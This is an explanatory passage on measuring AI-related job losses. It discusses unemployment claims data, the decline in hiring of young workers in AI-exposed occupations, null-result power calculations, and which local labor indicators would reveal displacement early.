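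The regional boundaries make the local figures harder to interpret. The lab's Bay Area region contains San Francisco, San Mateo, Santa Clara and San Benito counties, while Oakland and Berkeley are in a separate East Bay region. According to *AI and the Labor Market* from California EDD, the state agency that handles the claims, each claim is counted where the person lives, not where they worked. A San Francisco company's layoffs will therefore also show up in Sacramento, and people who live in other states may not appear in the California data.

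To check whether the claims data could detect AI layoffs, the lab looked at six large employers that had publicly linked mass layoffs to AI. Their workers filed a steady 100 or so claims a week before the layoffs, and claims jumped the week the layoffs happened. About 58% of the affected employees filed within ten weeks. The data can evidently detect a large, sudden layoff, but not an employer's decision to leave a job unfilled. A company that blames AI may also have had other reasons to cut staff.

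That is a serious gap, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that reduced hiring, not layoffs, accounts for most of the decline among young workers. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, which is the 19% gap. Roughly half of that 19% therefore comes from growth in less exposed jobs, and some people may have taken those jobs because they couldn't find office work.

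The gap was 15% in the July 2025 data and has since widened. Interest rates can't easily explain the widening, because they peaked long before. The gap also remains after excluding technology firms and computer occupations. But the payroll data include only firms that stayed in the sample throughout, and they show a larger gap than national surveys do.

The Census Bureau's hiring study, *You're (not) Hired*, found that the sudden drop in young people's hiring rate had largely reversed by early 2025, but only because the most exposed industries now employed fewer young people. An industry that has 100 young workers and hires 20 a year has a hiring rate of 20%. If its young workforce shrinks to 88, hiring 17.6 a year produces the same rate. A forecaster who tracked only the rate would wrongly conclude that young people's employment had recovered.

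Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used the same kind of Census data to look further back. They calculated how much young people's employment fell in exposed industries relative to other industries, then subtracted the same figure for workers aged 35 to 44. This relative decline was about 16% by the end of 2025. In the same industries, it was about 15% after the 2001 recession and 18% after the 2008–09 recession, long before generative AI.

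A relative decline among young people is therefore not specific to AI. In the earlier episodes, though, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs, while this time their employment seems not to have fallen. Meng and Chen's estimate from a separate household survey is also negative, but it shrinks from about 12% to 2% when they give every group of workers equal weight.

Liberty Street Economics found that junior and senior postings fell in parallel, which doesn't fit the hiring evidence well. Employers may advertise junior positions and then hire more experienced people or leave the positions unfilled. Postings may also be becoming a less reliable guide to hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research in which generative AI led employers to post more jobs that they were less intent on filling.

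### What a null result can hide

A study may find no significant effect because AI has displaced almost nobody, or because the estimates are too imprecise to detect the displacement. In their paper on null results, Meng and Chen examine how large an effect would still be consistent with the existing data.

Meng and Chen start from how much people use AI. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed Americans aged 18 to 64 spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI, and they reported that it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. Each hour of use therefore saved roughly 0.36 hours. As a benchmark, Meng and Chen suppose that employers turn all the saved time into lower employment, which makes the employment response 0.36 per unit of AI time.

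They then re-estimated two earlier comparisons of more and less exposed occupations and calculated the largest job losses consistent with the confidence intervals. The largest response is 0.39 for a comparison from the Yale Budget Lab, above the benchmark of 0.36, and 0.45 for one by Chandar, above a benchmark of 0.35. Neither study can therefore rule out that employers turned every saved hour into lost employment.

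Meng and Chen don't convert these responses into a number of jobs, but a rough estimate is possible. If people use AI for 5% of their hours, a response of 0.36 lowers employment by about 1.8%. Of the 151 million jobs in Digital Planet's index, that is about 2.7 million, which matches the low end of its forecast. Digital Planet's central figure of 9.3 million is about 6.2% of jobs, which would require a response of more than 1.2. Under the same assumptions, the data rule out losses on that scale so far.

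The calculation assumes that AI hours are proportional to exposure, which the data on 22 occupation groups don't establish, and that employment responds equally in every occupation. Meng and Chen also made some choices after seeing the results. Several margins are narrow, so other reasonable choices might rule out the benchmark. These limitations are not evidence that the hidden losses exist.

In a separate comparison of 686 occupations, the standard error would have to fall by 51% to 64% to rule out the benchmark. That would take roughly four to eight times as much independent data, since standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size. Comparisons between metros would probably rule out even less, because exposure varies much less between metros than between occupations.

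### Why losses among young workers barely show in local totals

Suppose people aged 22 to 25 hold 8% of the jobs in every occupation, and exposed occupations make up 40% of jobs in office metros and 30% in other metros. Suppose also that AI reduces this age group's employment in exposed occupations by 19% and affects nobody else.

| Outcome | Office metros | Other metros | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
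| Total employment | −0.61% | −0.46% | 0.15 points |
| Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds | −7.6% | −5.7% | 1.9 points |

If unexplained changes in a metro's total employment have a standard deviation of three points, comparing 100 metros of each kind gives a standard error of about 0.42 points, nearly three times the gap. A researcher would need more than 3,000 metros of each kind for the gap to reach two standard errors. Youth employment probably varies more, but even if its standard deviation were six points, 100 metros of each kind would be just enough for its gap to reach that threshold.

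The effect on total employment could be smaller still. If young people who can't get office jobs work in restaurants or hospitals in the same metro, total employment may not fall, though they may earn and learn less than they would have in an office. If they move away or stay in education, the metro's unemployment rate may not rise either.

National data suggest that the unemployment rate is a poor test of displacement forecasts. In *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, a Dallas Fed study, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) found a decline in employment linked to AI exposure only among younger workers. The decline came mainly from fewer people moving straight into a job from outside the labor force, as many do after finishing their education. Layoffs and changes in unemployed people's chances of finding work contributed much less, so the effect on the overall unemployment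 rate was slight.

Several other outcomes should reveal such losses sooner.

| Outcome | What it would show early | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Number of young people hired, by county and industry | Employers cutting back on recruitment | No detail on occupations |
| Moves from outside the workforce into jobs | Graduates who never find a first job | Surveys are too small for most metros |
| First jobs and pay of local graduates | People settling for other work | Many graduates move away |
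| Hires that replace departing staff | Offices shrinking without layoffs | Normal turnover can look similar |

Data on hires by county and industry are probably the best choice for a local forecast, because they come from administrative records and cover the whole country. A forecaster could rank commuting zones now by how far she expects hiring of 22-to-24-year-olds to fall in exposed industries, relative to other industries and to older workers. Her baseline could be how far the same measure fell in each zone after the 2001 and 2008–09 recessions. If the exposure map predicted the new declines no better than this baseline, it would add little to what economists already know about young workers in a weak job market.
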